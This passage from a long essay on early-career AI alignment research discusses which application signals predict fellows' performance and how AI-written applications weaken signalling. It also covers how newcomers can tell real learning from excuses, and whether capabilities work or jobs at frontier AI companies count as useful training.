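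### Do the same signals predict good work?

The coding test is the clearest case of a signal that helps people get admitted but doesn't predict how well they do afterwards. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three earlier cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) that all took the same commercial test. The test's AUC for predicting admission was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

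The results suggest that, among the people MATS admits, better coders don't make noticeably better fellows. Someone who already codes well enough to pass would therefore gain little by spending a first project on getting faster. Coding may still matter, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as unusual knowledge of the field. Comparing them with good coders who lacked that strength can hide a real benefit of coding, or even make it look harmful. The samples were also small, between 57 and 71 fellows. The analysis recommended dropping this test or giving it less weight, but MATS still has a three-to-five-hour coding assessment in its winter 2027 process.

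No other part of the application reliably predicted mentors' ratings either. Together, the features available for each cohort explained 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 of the variance in ratings. (The summary page rounds this to "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher.) Even 0.34 leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained, and it is probably too high, because with at least seven features and only 67 fellows, random features would explain about a tenth by chance. The cohort with 0.08 had fewer features, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

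The pages seem to disagree about publication records because they concern different outcomes. The summary page recommends continuing to ask about them because they were the most consistent signal across cohorts. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that no feature was a consistently strong predictor of ratings. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that a publication record contributed most to predicting whether fellows in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 would publish later. People who have published tend to publish again, which is useful if a selector wants papers, but it doesn't show that mentors thought their work was better.

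Even that result is weakly supported. AUCs for all the features together ranged from 0.72 to 0.78, but the analyst tested each model on the same people used to build it, which inflates the AUCs. One cohort had only 21 fellows, and in cohort 9.0 only 13 of 87 had published anything yet.

References from safety organisations also look much less impressive here. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows who had one received an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. Once the analyst controlled for the central reviewers' scores, having such a reference did not improve the prediction. This is compatible with what employers told MATS, because employers care about what a referee says, and the data recorded only where the referee worked.

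Rejection from a fellowship is therefore weak evidence about a newcomer's ability. The fellowship makes offers to 5.5% of applicants, and application features are weak predictors of performance among those who get in, so selectors must be turning away many people who would have done well.

### What happens when AI can write the paper?

Spence's condition fails if AI makes good-looking work easy for everyone to produce. Imagine 100 applicants, 20 of them strong. Before AI, 16 of the strong applicants and 8 of the weak ones can produce a respectable paper, so two thirds of the people with papers are strong. If AI raises the number of weak applicants who can produce one from 8 to 48, that share drops to a quarter. A paper is then much weaker evidence that an applicant is strong, even if the strong applicants' papers are as good as before.

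Something like this has already happened to cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some workers a tool that wrote an application in one click. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in overall hiring or wages.

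Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used the same market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information. In their simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

Academic papers, which are closer to alignment research than freelance web work is, show a similar pattern. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers with such signs, the relationship reversed. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Kusumegi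 and colleagues worry that editors will judge papers by authors' affiliations instead, which would disadvantage newcomers without one.

Their data end in June 2024, before models could do much of the research in addition to the writing, and can't show that AI caused the change. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, a 2026 paper based on 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes instead that AI help isn't simply a mark of less serious scholarship. Both findings could be true, since a good researcher can use AI to write up good work, but readers can no longer tell from the prose whether the work is good.

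MATS has tried to protect its written questions by banning applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it. Its *Frequently asked questions* warns that MATS monitors for this and may disqualify applicants who do it. The rule was already on MATS's *Winter 2026* page. Yet *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that in the summer 2026 round, the detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could check.

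Some of these applicants may only have used AI to polish their English. Detector error probably explains little of the 37%, because *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram makes few mistakes even on short passages. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose essays on AI risk were flagged by Pangram, compared with 9.7% of those whose essays it judged human-written. Reviewers may have penalised the AI text, or the flagged essays may have been worse, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

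Reviewers marked 24 people as having cheated with AI on the research-taste test. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, but streams ranked only three of them. AI could produce answers that scored as well as a strong applicant's, so the score was useless as a signal unless someone caught the cheating.

Bans on AI are harder to justify when the job itself involves using it. Kidd says that researchers now have to be very proficient with AI, that some companies allow it in coding interviews, and that MATS is considering tests that do the same. Applicants to Nanda's stream can already use any AI tools they like. They spend about ten hours on a small interpretability problem, trying to find something interesting. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda also asks for a write-up of what they learned, and allows up to two extra hours for the summary because he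 values communication. If everyone has the same tools, applicants differ in how well they choose what to try and notice when a result is wrong.

A first project can supply the same kind of evidence. AI can write clean code and a confident report for the probing replication, so neither shows much about the newcomer any more. A dated research log would show more, though AI could fake that too. A half-hour conversation in which a mentor asks why the newcomer tried chemistry is harder to fake.

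Employers are also moving towards observing candidates for longer. Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

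## When does "I am learning" become an excuse?

A mentor who works with someone for three months can see whether they are improving. A newcomer working alone has to judge that for themselves, and the advice to put learning first lets them justify their choice of project by saying they are learning. Sometimes that is true, but sometimes it is an excuse for choosing work because it was comfortable or fun.

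### Critch's letter

In 2018, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), wrote a letter about a closely related problem. A correspondent published it as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*.

Critch was responding to the advice that anyone who cares about AI safety should go into capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. He made an exception for very junior researchers who use such work to build their skills. He worried that the rest would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. His worry was not that they would speed up a dangerous technology, or that they would fail to change their employer's culture and get discouraged.

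Critch had seen this in other fields. Some environmentalists who care about climate change study the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree and tell themselves that they are working on the climate. To judge whether the work was relevant, he mostly asked them how it was likely to have an impact, rather than relying on his own view. Some could only say that it seemed relevant somehow. Others described a long series of uncertain steps leading to the climate, and added that it wasn't their job to defend the relevance of their work. He had also met political scientists who worried about nuclear war but spent their time on a small generalisation of a voting theorem that they didn't expect anybody to use.

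He also knew people in both fields who did much better. Some climate scientists seemed to have roughly estimated their own chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air. Some political scientists started from a particular geopolitical outcome and worked backwards to what it would require.

Critch thinks society can reasonably pay people to study tree roots, provided everyone understands that the money supports intellectual freedom and development and doesn't prevent climate change. If people pretend it does, others get a false sense of security about which problems somebody is handling.

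Suppose forty people say they work on detecting lies in language models, but only eight are doing work that a team building a detector could use. A funder who counts forty may decide that the problem has enough people and spend the money elsewhere. If the other thirty-two had said they were practising, the funder would have counted eight. Critch expected the same thing to happen inside AI companies, with departments full of people who "seem to really care" but do no relevant research. He also thought that people start new AI companies in new places because they believe being near a technology makes it safer, and that this worsens the race between developers.

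His evidence is an unspecified number of conversations, although he calls the pattern extremely prevalent. One reader of the letter accepted the pattern but doubted that a field should try to get rid of it. Suppose a fifth of a field's members make four fifths of its important advances, and within that group, the fifth who choose their problems strategically make four fifths of the group's advances. Then 4% of the members make 64% of the advances. Each of them contributes about forty times as much as each of the others, on average, but a field that turned the others away would lose more than a third of its progress. The reader suggested that it might be better to let the field grow and accept that most people will rationalise. The 80/20 split is an assumption, though, and the calculation ignores the harm Critch was worried about, since the funder in the example would still count forty people.

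### His remedy

Critch's warning was about what to tell large numbers of people. His advice to individuals choosing a career is different, and it doesn't rule out capabilities research. He advises them to get into a good graduate programme, learn by doing, and concentrate on whatever helps them personally to understand AI safety, without worrying early on about whether they are contributing. He also advises them to describe a project as something that might help *them* understand safety, not as something that might help with safety.

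What a person needs to learn can be quite different from what the field needs to know. Critch thinks a beginner's earliest results are valuable because they fill gaps in the beginner's own understanding, and that this is "all the justification you need". He thinks that once beginners know enough to contribute, they should start to consider the social impact of their work and gradually move from what he calls "consume" mode to "produce" mode.

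Another reader objected that someone who spends most of their early career consuming gets no practice at producing research and doesn't find out whether it suits them. The reader had met people who absorbed large amounts of material as students, then got lost when they had to find and study a problem nobody had written about. This is a good objection to years of reading, but it applies less to what Critch proposed. He tells people to learn by doing, and he says they can "consume" skills by producing things that aren't worth much to anyone else, so in his terms a replication is mostly consumption.

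### Two kinds of pretence

A newcomer who follows Critch's advice won't pass off practice as a contribution. They will describe the two-week probing replication as a way to learn how probes work, not as progress against deceptive AI.

Someone could still pass off irrelevant work as practice. Suppose they spend two weeks on a model that predicts football scores, because they like football, and call it training for alignment research. Critch tries to rule this out, since he wants people to learn things that will help them understand safety. But he also says that the work may help in a way particular to the learner, and nobody else can check that. So although his advice stops people from exaggerating their contribution to the field, they can still exaggerate how much the work helps them understand safety.

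Newcomers who present practice as a contribution mislead funders and colleagues. If they instead justify irrelevant work as practice, they mostly harm themselves, because they lose months they could have spent on something better.

A claim to have contributed is fairly easy to test, for example by asking people who build lie detectors whether they would use the result. It is hard to refute a claim to be learning, because almost any work teaches something. Even the football model teaches data cleaning and how to split a dataset. The benefits of learning also come later, so a poor result today doesn't disprove the claim. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?* points out that nobody has a good unit for career capital, so nobody can show that the newcomer has gained too little.

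Nearly every newcomer can truthfully say "I am learning," so a mentor can't use that statement to identify those who chose their project in order to learn. Suppose half of a group of newcomers did. If one of them says "I am learning," the chance that this person is in that half is still 50%. The mentor can find out more by asking which skill the newcomer is learning and when they will stop. If 80% of those who chose their project in order to learn have a good answer, and only 20% of the others do, a good answer raises the chance to 80%.

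People can also switch between the two claims without noticing. They say they are only learning when asked what the project will do for AI safety, but say the results might be useful when asked what they have learned.

People who aren't lazy can still want "I am learning" as an excuse. 80,000 Hours' *Are our most engaged readers overweighting career capital?* compares safe options, such as consulting or graduate study, with unusual projects that have a small chance of achieving something exceptional. People prefer the safe option partly because they dislike risk, but also because the next steps are clear and nobody will find the choice odd. Career capital then gives them a respectable reason for choosing it. 80,000 Hours grants that overconfidence can push people the other way, but guesses that most lean towards safety.

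It also argues that impact varies more than career capital. In its author's experience, one serious option rarely offers more than twice the career capital of another, but it can have ten or more times the impact. In its example, the safe option scores 2 for career capital and 1 for impact, while the unusual one scores 1 for career capital and 10 for impact. If the scores simply add up, the safe option wins only when a point of career capital is worth more than nine points of impact.

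A tenfold difference in direct impact matters less for a first project, since ten times a tiny impact is still tiny. But if two projects would teach a newcomer about the same amount, "I am learning" is no reason to choose one over the other.

### Learning with no end in sight

Some people choose a project for good reasons and then lose sight of them. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as pursuing a proxy goal. A newcomer who wants to reduce existential risk decides that they need machine learning, starts to study it, and after a while is just trying to get better at machine learning.

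The post objects to learning machine learning only when people start without knowing which part of the alignment problem the skill is for, which subskills that part requires, how long to spend, or what evidence should make them stop. Its other examples of proxies include replicating a paper and solving inner alignment (getting a trained model to pursue the goal its developers trained it towards). According to the post, the real goal is to survive and to preserve the value of the far future.

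It advises people to be cautious about spending many months on a project without a justifiable theory of impact, and mentions projects of three months or more as a common case. But it concedes that someone who demands a complete story before doing anything may end up doing nothing. It asks only that people notice when their work has no clear path to the real goal, and occasionally question whether a project merely seems useful.

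This is still stricter than Critch, who would let someone work without a theory of impact well into a PhD. The two positions are compatible if someone starting a long learning project has to explain how it would build a skill and how that skill could lead to later work that might reduce risk. The later work can be vague at first, but the skill has to be specific because acquiring it is supposed to be the reason for the project.

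The post also warns against spending years studying mathematics or computer science, or getting degrees in them, and claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. A commenter disagreed, arguing that past innovations, especially in new fields, came from broadly and deeply educated people, often through fragmented research where nobody was thinking about a high-level goal. The commenter added that nobody is close to solving alignment, so the ability to engage with current research may not be worth much. Advice to avoid long training might just produce more researchers like those the field already has.

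The commenter's only evidence for the historical claim is that many alignment researchers who have made important contributions have PhDs. The point about resemblance is harder to answer. The seven-traps post leaves some room for it by warning readers that they can overcorrect for each trap. A broad education may well be a good bet for some people, but they can't say in advance which part of it will help with alignment, so they should probably describe it as intellectual freedom, as Critch would.

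### Lock-in

An excuse that lasts two weeks does little harm, but later choices can build on the project it justified. A newcomer might spend a year on sparse autoencoders because a tutorial used them, then apply for a PhD with the results and get a supervisor who works on the same thing. By the fourth year, they could owe their reputation and most of their professional friendships to sparse autoencoders without ever having seriously asked whether the method will help with alignment.

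*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* says that people often go for years without questioning assumptions that would greatly affect what they want to think about, and by then they are stuck in a research life that depends on those assumptions. Its author, who spent about a decade on these problems, also describes people who take a job two steps removed from the hard parts and talk themselves into believing they are addressing them. The author would much rather they said openly that working on the hard parts demands more than they want to give.

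The proposed remedy is for people to assume they already defer to others on many important questions, find out which, and gradually investigate those for themselves. The seven-traps post has similar advice for newcomers who take on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help. It argues that they will find the research harder because they don't know what constraints a solution has to meet. This advice is compatible with the years of deference that Shah recommends, since a student can accept an advisor's choice of problem and still ask for the reasons.

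*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how changing direction early in a career affects a person's prospects. It studied the 171,347 PhD applications that one large American university received over about a decade, up to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was moving to a different subject from their previous degree. After controlling for grades, background and other factors, a move of average size was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, compared with an overall rate of 15%. An undergraduate average 0.06 points lower was associated with about the same reduction.

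Students who had changed subject also took longer to graduate. Their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower than that of students who hadn't, but they had about as many publications and citations.

These costs are fairly small, and they were measured for moves between whole disciplines, which are usually bigger than moves between kinds of alignment research. People who change subject may also differ from those who don't in ways the data don't capture. The costs may grow with seniority. Earlier research that Xiang and colleagues cite found that established scientists who change field have fewer publications and citations, and that scientists tend to avoid large moves even when substantial grants are available for a new topic.

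The main obstacle to changing course, then, is probably that newcomers never get round to reconsidering, rather than that admissions committees penalise the switch. Keeping in touch with someone in the field they say they are heading for might help with both problems. In the admissions data, the penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who published in the new field, though the difference was not statistically significant on the main measure.

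### How to test the claim

Someone who says that their project will reduce risk should be able to explain how. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, uses to choose between projects. He begins by asking whether he can tell himself a "believable story" in which the project reduces existential risk from AI. Ideally, he would estimate the effect in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

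A believable story for the probing replication might be that an AI company plans to rely on truth probes, somebody there reads that accuracy fell to 61% on a new subject, the company fixes the weakness, and the improved probe later catches a dangerous lie. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a working lie detector will one day prevent a catastrophe, and a one in 100,000 chance that this replication determines whether the detector works. The result is a tenth of a microdoom, equivalent to saving about 800 of the 8 billion people alive today. If the replication's chance of making that difference is only one in ten million, the result is equivalent to saving eight people.

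Nobody can tell those two chances apart for a two-week replication, so the total is close to meaningless. The exercise is still useful because the newcomer has to write down the steps and may notice that they don't believe one of them.

A project meant as practice doesn't need this story, but its author should be able to answer some other questions.

1. Which skill will it teach, and what later work needs that skill?
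2. Why this project, and not a relevant one that would teach the same thing?
3. What date or evidence will end it?
4. Who else will check?

To count as a skill, what you are learning has to be specific enough for someone else to test, such as "finding out why a training run has failed". "Getting better at machine learning" is too vague. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends working out which problems to solve before choosing skills, because the skills depend on the problems. A complete beginner may not know which problems to solve yet, but they can choose a skill that several kinds of alignment research need.

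The comparison with a relevant project is easy to skip. In his 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man who argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he hears that his friend cares mainly about human welfare, he decides that the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks people often argue like this to protect something they already wanted to do. They find one way it serves the new goal and don't ask whether anything else would serve it better.

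The option that is best for one purpose is rarely the best for another. If a newcomer has twenty possible projects, and there is no relation between how enjoyable each one is and how much it teaches, the most enjoyable has a 5% chance of also being the most instructive. The chance is higher if people learn more from work they enjoy, but the two would have to be very closely related for a match to be likely.

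Learning value and direct impact seem only weakly related. Critch's 2020 overview of AI research areas scores ten areas separately for how helpful they are to existential safety and how much researchers learn about existential safety by working in them. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.1. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason, got 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, while accountability in machine learning got 8 and 3. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they describe whole areas, so they are weak evidence about a particular project. But they suggest that someone who wants both benefits should look for an area that scores fairly well on both, such as interpretability, which got 8 and 6.

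Lewis also gives reasons not to apply this too harshly. Someone with very few options has less to explain, so a newcomer whose only mentor offers a single project can reasonably take it. Calling a project a decent way to learn is also much less suspicious than calling it the best way, and a biased person may still be right.

A stopping rule should include both a date and some evidence, because a newcomer with only a date may carry on for two months after learning what they came for, and one with only evidence may wait forever. Sherburn also asks how long a project will take, whether he can get feedback within the first day or week, and how easy it would be to leave if something better came up. A newcomer who has promised the results to three other people may ignore even a strict stopping rule.

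Whoever checks should know enough to recognise the skill and shouldn't benefit if the project continues. They can ask how the work is supposed to help, a question Critch learned plenty from asking people. They don't need to accuse anyone of making excuses, and Lewis warns that accusations of bias invite counter-accusations and are hard to settle.

None of these writers reports testing whether such questions help newcomers learn more. Anyone who knows the questions can prepare good answers, so the same person should ask them again when the date arrives. This procedure is too much for a three-day mini-project, but it is worthwhile when a project will take months or a short one keeps growing.

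### Two invented newcomers

Ines has a physics degree and plans to spend three weeks training an image classifier on CIFAR, a standard set of small pictures. Nobody will learn anything about AI risk from her results. But she eventually hopes to train models that hide a goal, so that other researchers can practise finding it, and for that she will need to diagnose failed training runs.

She considered two alignment papers that would teach her the same skill, but one training run for either takes nine hours on her computer, so she could try about one fix a day, or fifteen in three weeks. An image classifier trains in ten minutes, so she can try several fixes an hour. She will stop after three weeks, or sooner if two runs in a row come within one percentage point of the published accuracy. If she can't get the model to learn anything in the first week, she will take a course instead. A former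 classmate who works as a machine learning engineer has the end date in his calendar, and that day he will give her a training script with three hidden bugs and an afternoon to find them.

Ines passes. Three weeks is short enough that she could have skipped some of the preparation. She finds two of the bugs and moves on to one of the alignment papers. When people ask about the classifier, she says it was practice.

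Marek has been a web developer for six years and has spent seven months on a dashboard for browsing the features of sparse autoencoders. This sounds much more like alignment research than anything Ines is doing. He says he is learning interpretability, but when a friend asks what he can do now that he couldn't do in the spring, he mostly describes improvements to the dashboard. He chose the project because he was already good at dashboards, and didn't look for one that would have made him run experiments. He planned to take two months, but now he will stop when the dashboard is finished, and nobody is checking on him. When the friend points this out, Marek says that researchers might find the tool useful, but he hasn't asked any.

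He fails on every question, but the seven months needn't be a complete waste. He could show the dashboard to three interpretability researchers. If one of them wants it, he can stop calling it practice and defend it as a contribution by explaining what that researcher will do with it. If none of them does, he could spend two weeks using it to answer one question about a model, which would finally give him some practice at interpretability. Or he could keep building it because he enjoys it, and tell people it's a hobby.

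## Does work that is not about safety count as training?

Ines's image classifier was good practice for alignment research, though it had nothing to do with safety. People use the same argument to justify much bigger commitments, such as spending years in ordinary machine learning, doing capabilities research, or joining the companies that build the most powerful models. They all learn something, but not always the skills alignment research requires, and some of the work could increase the risks they hope to reduce.

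### Ordinary machine learning

Suppose someone who has spent two years predicting which customers will cancel their phone contracts tries the probing replication. They might find the near-duplicate statements behind the 97% in an hour instead of a day and a half, because they are used to finding duplicates in customer records. But they would be less likely to ask whether the probe had picked up what the model treats as true or only what people often write, since that question never came up in their old job.

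Psychologists call carrying a skill from one task to another "transfer". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that laboratory attempts to produce it have had limited success, even between similar tasks. It also suggests that working on several types of problem may simply give people more strategies to choose from. If so, a varied job outside alignment would be better training than one that repeats the same analysis for two years.

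*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) proposes that practice builds rules linking a cue to an action, and that a rule carries over if its cue is abstract enough to turn up in the new task. "This score is too good, so look for leaked test data" would carry over from phone contracts to truth probes, but "This customer has two account numbers, so merge the records" wouldn't. The account is about attention training, so it may not apply to research skills, but it fits this example well.

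More direct evidence comes from studying researchers who change topic. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further a researcher moves from their earlier work. According to Physics World, the smallest moves led to a high-impact paper 7.4% of the time and the largest only 2.2%. The penalty appeared at every career stage, and even among scientists who switched to COVID-19 research during the pandemic.

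Training in ordinary machine learning and later switching to alignment is a move of this kind, though a fairly short one, because both fields use the same tools. Part of the penalty may also come from losing contacts and reputation, and a beginner has little of either to lose. But Xiang and colleagues also found a penalty among PhD applicants. They suggest that these applicants may lack training in the new field, or that admissions committees may see them as a poor fit.

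In the same admissions data, experience in an undergraduate research programme was associated with an 8.1 percentage point higher chance of admission, about ten times the penalty for an average change of subject. Committees may therefore care more about whether an applicant has done research than about its subject. The advantage could come mostly from what the experience signals rather than the skills it builds, since students from these programmes didn't graduate any faster.

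Ordinary machine learning work counts as training, but mainly for skills that develop quickly. A newcomer who can already debug a training run and is suspicious of good results will probably gain more from a month on an alignment problem than from another year of ordinary machine learning.

### The case against capabilities research

Capabilities research teaches more of what an alignment researcher needs. Someone trying to make language models cheaper to train learns how large models behave during training and has to test ideas that nobody has tried. They get much less practice at asking what a model might do when nobody is checking it. Critch exempted very junior people from his warning about this work, but other critics don't exempt them.

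In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (December 2022), Rob Bensinger set out the views of Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. Soares would like the world to pause any work that might hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, until researchers understand alignment better. He doesn't expect a pause, but thinks each person who stays out of capabilities research gives humanity a little more time.

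Soares accepts that more capable models would teach researchers something about alignment. But he thinks they mainly help with work that many people can do in parallel, whereas the field is short of serial progress, in which each step depends on the one before. He also thinks researchers already have plenty of models to study, and understand them poorly. He wants researchers to run experiments as well as develop theory, so his argument doesn't count against the probing replication or Ines's classifier.

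For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and published the eleven replies it received. One adviser imagines that humanity survives for five years after inventing AGI, and that some alignment problem takes twenty years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If they had exactly ten, and capabilities research shortened that to eight, they would run out of time with a tenth of the problem unsolved.

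Soares thinks publishing capabilities results is even worse than producing them. He would object even to announcing that something is possible without revealing the method, because competitors would then know what to try.

### The dispute over junior researchers

One commenter thought the post would deter the wrong people. If OpenAI stopped doing capabilities research, AGI might arrive slightly later, but a bright PhD student who stopped would delay it by almost nothing and miss a lot of learning. The commenter often tried out ideas for improving AI systems, and usually found that they failed, that somebody else had already tried them, or that the problem was more complicated than it looked. In the commenter's view, someone who avoided such ideas for fear of advancing AI would understand it less well, and might worry more about imminent AGI because they would never see their clever ideas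 fail. Anyone who did find a dangerous idea could keep it to themselves.

Another commenter agreed that people should try things out and that they could leave a dangerous result unpublished. But this is harder in a job where people have to publish to advance. The same commenter rejected the argument that people can ignore the harm their work does because their effect is negligible. Most people also have about zero effect on whether anyone solves alignment, so the same reasoning would justify ignoring the benefit. A student should therefore compare the expected harm with the expected benefit, however small both are.

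One of the eleven advisers estimates that one more capabilities researcher adds about one part in 6,000 to the field, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Suppose that 600 people do alignment research (a made-up figure) and that everyone in a field contributes equally. A newcomer who spends two years on capabilities research would then advance that field by about three hours. If what they learn makes them 20% more productive over the next ten years of alignment research, they add the equivalent of two extra years of work, which advances alignment by about 29 hours.

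This looks like a good trade unless an hour of capabilities progress does about ten times as much harm as an hour of alignment progress does good. The adviser who did the first half of this calculation doesn't think faster capabilities progress today reduces safety much, but someone who agrees with Soares could easily think it does.

The calculation also makes capabilities research look better than it is. Another adviser points out that top researchers account for a large share of progress, so a newcomer talented enough to learn a great deal may do much more harm than average. More importantly, the calculation compares two years of capabilities research with doing nothing for two years. If the newcomer could learn the same skills from an alignment project, they would get the 29 hours of benefit without the three hours of harm, plus whatever the project itself contributed.

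The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of what newcomers do isn't capabilities research in Soares's sense. A third commenter didn't count their own six months of studying reinforcement learning and language models as capabilities research, because they hadn't improved on anything people could already do. The commenter who rejected the argument from negligible effects thought that even most machine learning PhDs don't contribute meaningfully to capabilities.

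One of the advisers says people should avoid work on AGI bottlenecks, mainly making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions. This applies even if they would learn a lot. But the same adviser tells students "don't sweat it", because very few student projects end up mattering. The adviser says students should choose whatever will teach them the most, remembering that an alignment project is more likely to teach them about alignment.

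### Jobs at leading AI companies

A capabilities research job at an AI company can offer excellent colleagues, a famous name on a CV and a high salary. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers that career capital was probably the biggest effect of working at a leading AI company, since beginners would have little impact, good or bad. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that a year later it was more worried about these jobs and more cautious about recommending them. 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in August 2024.

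The latest full revision of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) still describes the career capital from working at such a company as among the best that many people can get for working in AI safety. However, it recommends avoiding most jobs at these companies unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company. Most of the jobs, including sales, fundraising and research on more powerful models, mainly help the company build advanced AI sooner. 80,000 Hours is much more positive about safety research, information security and some governance roles.

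The jobs also differ in what they teach. One adviser recommends technical roles to juniors who can get them, because the good from the skills they gain probably outweighs the harm from their small contribution to capabilities. The adviser also warns that raising money or creating hype for a company can greatly speed up AI while teaching little that is useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours expects fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, to speed up AI less than building larger models. Fine-tuning is also closer to alignment, since researchers often use it to change how a model behaves.

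80,000 Hours thinks "someone else would have done it anyway" is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours is also wary of taking a slightly harmful job to do more good later. It doesn't rule this out, but it recommends trying hard to build the same career capital elsewhere.

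It describes the jobs as suited to people who understand the risks well, question the impact of their own work and aren't easily swayed by social pressure. They should also be able to afford to leave, and the 2023 version suggested saving six to twelve months' expenses.

Its advisers disagree much more sharply than this balanced advice suggests. One thinks that people in effective altruism worry too much about speeding up AI, because one engineer's contribution is usually small and easy to outweigh. Another calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that the more careful companies win. A third objects to publishing any advance in capabilities, and tells people either to join a company that keeps its research private and doesn't advance the state of the art, or not to work at all.

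Benjamin Todd gives his more recent view in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks people disagree mostly because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is and whether alignment research can prevent one. He also notes how convenient it is to conclude that the best way to help is to work for a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He wants anyone who concludes this to question their motives and to have a concrete plan they couldn't carry out elsewhere.

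Some people do leave and use what they learned. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. These examples show little about how often people who join to do capabilities research later move to alignment, because 80,000 Hours chose them for having gone well and both people already worked on governance or policy.

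### Drift on the job

One of the eleven advisers wouldn't be surprised if someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to improve their machine learning eventually agreed that people exaggerate the risk, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them when they started. In this adviser's story, the person first makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire what the systems can do. Another adviser says that staff at companies doing capabilities research tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects motivated reasoning and conformity.

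These are the advisers' impressions, and none reports measuring how often it happens. A change of mind may also be an improvement. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in November 2025, partly because he expected to learn a great deal there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he is lucky to have worked out and published many of his views first. He planned to stay in touch with people who think differently and to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave, but he refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views. A newcomer has few considered views to compare later ones with, so the same job is riskier for them in this respect.

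People can also keep their views but never get round to leaving. Pay often rewards staying for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should. Success may make it harder to change direction. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how scientists responded to the deep learning revolution, suggests that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly because they still benefited from their existing work.

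A small yearly chance of giving up the plan adds up over time. If 10% of people give it up each year (again an invented figure), 81% still have it after two years but only 59% after five. In the earlier calculation, the expected benefit of a two-year stay would then fall from 29 hours of alignment progress to 24. For someone who stayed five years but learned little after the second, the expected benefit would be only 17 hours, and they would have advanced capabilities by seven hours, compared with three for the two-year stay.

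Todd suggests committing in writing to what would make you reassess, and having a few close friends who will tell you when your standards slip. One of the advisers supports junior capabilities roles only for people who keep reading the research and keep friends who worry about AI risk. Another would be most excited to see alignment researchers spend some time inside the companies and some outside.

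Leaving doesn't always restore a person's independence. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or mention that they had signed. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they would have to assess.

### Would a safety project teach the same skill?

Ines used an image classifier because the relevant training runs were too slow for practice. A reason that specific justifies going outside the field. Anyone considering a job outside safety needs a reason at least as specific, because the job can last for years and safety projects can teach many of the same skills.

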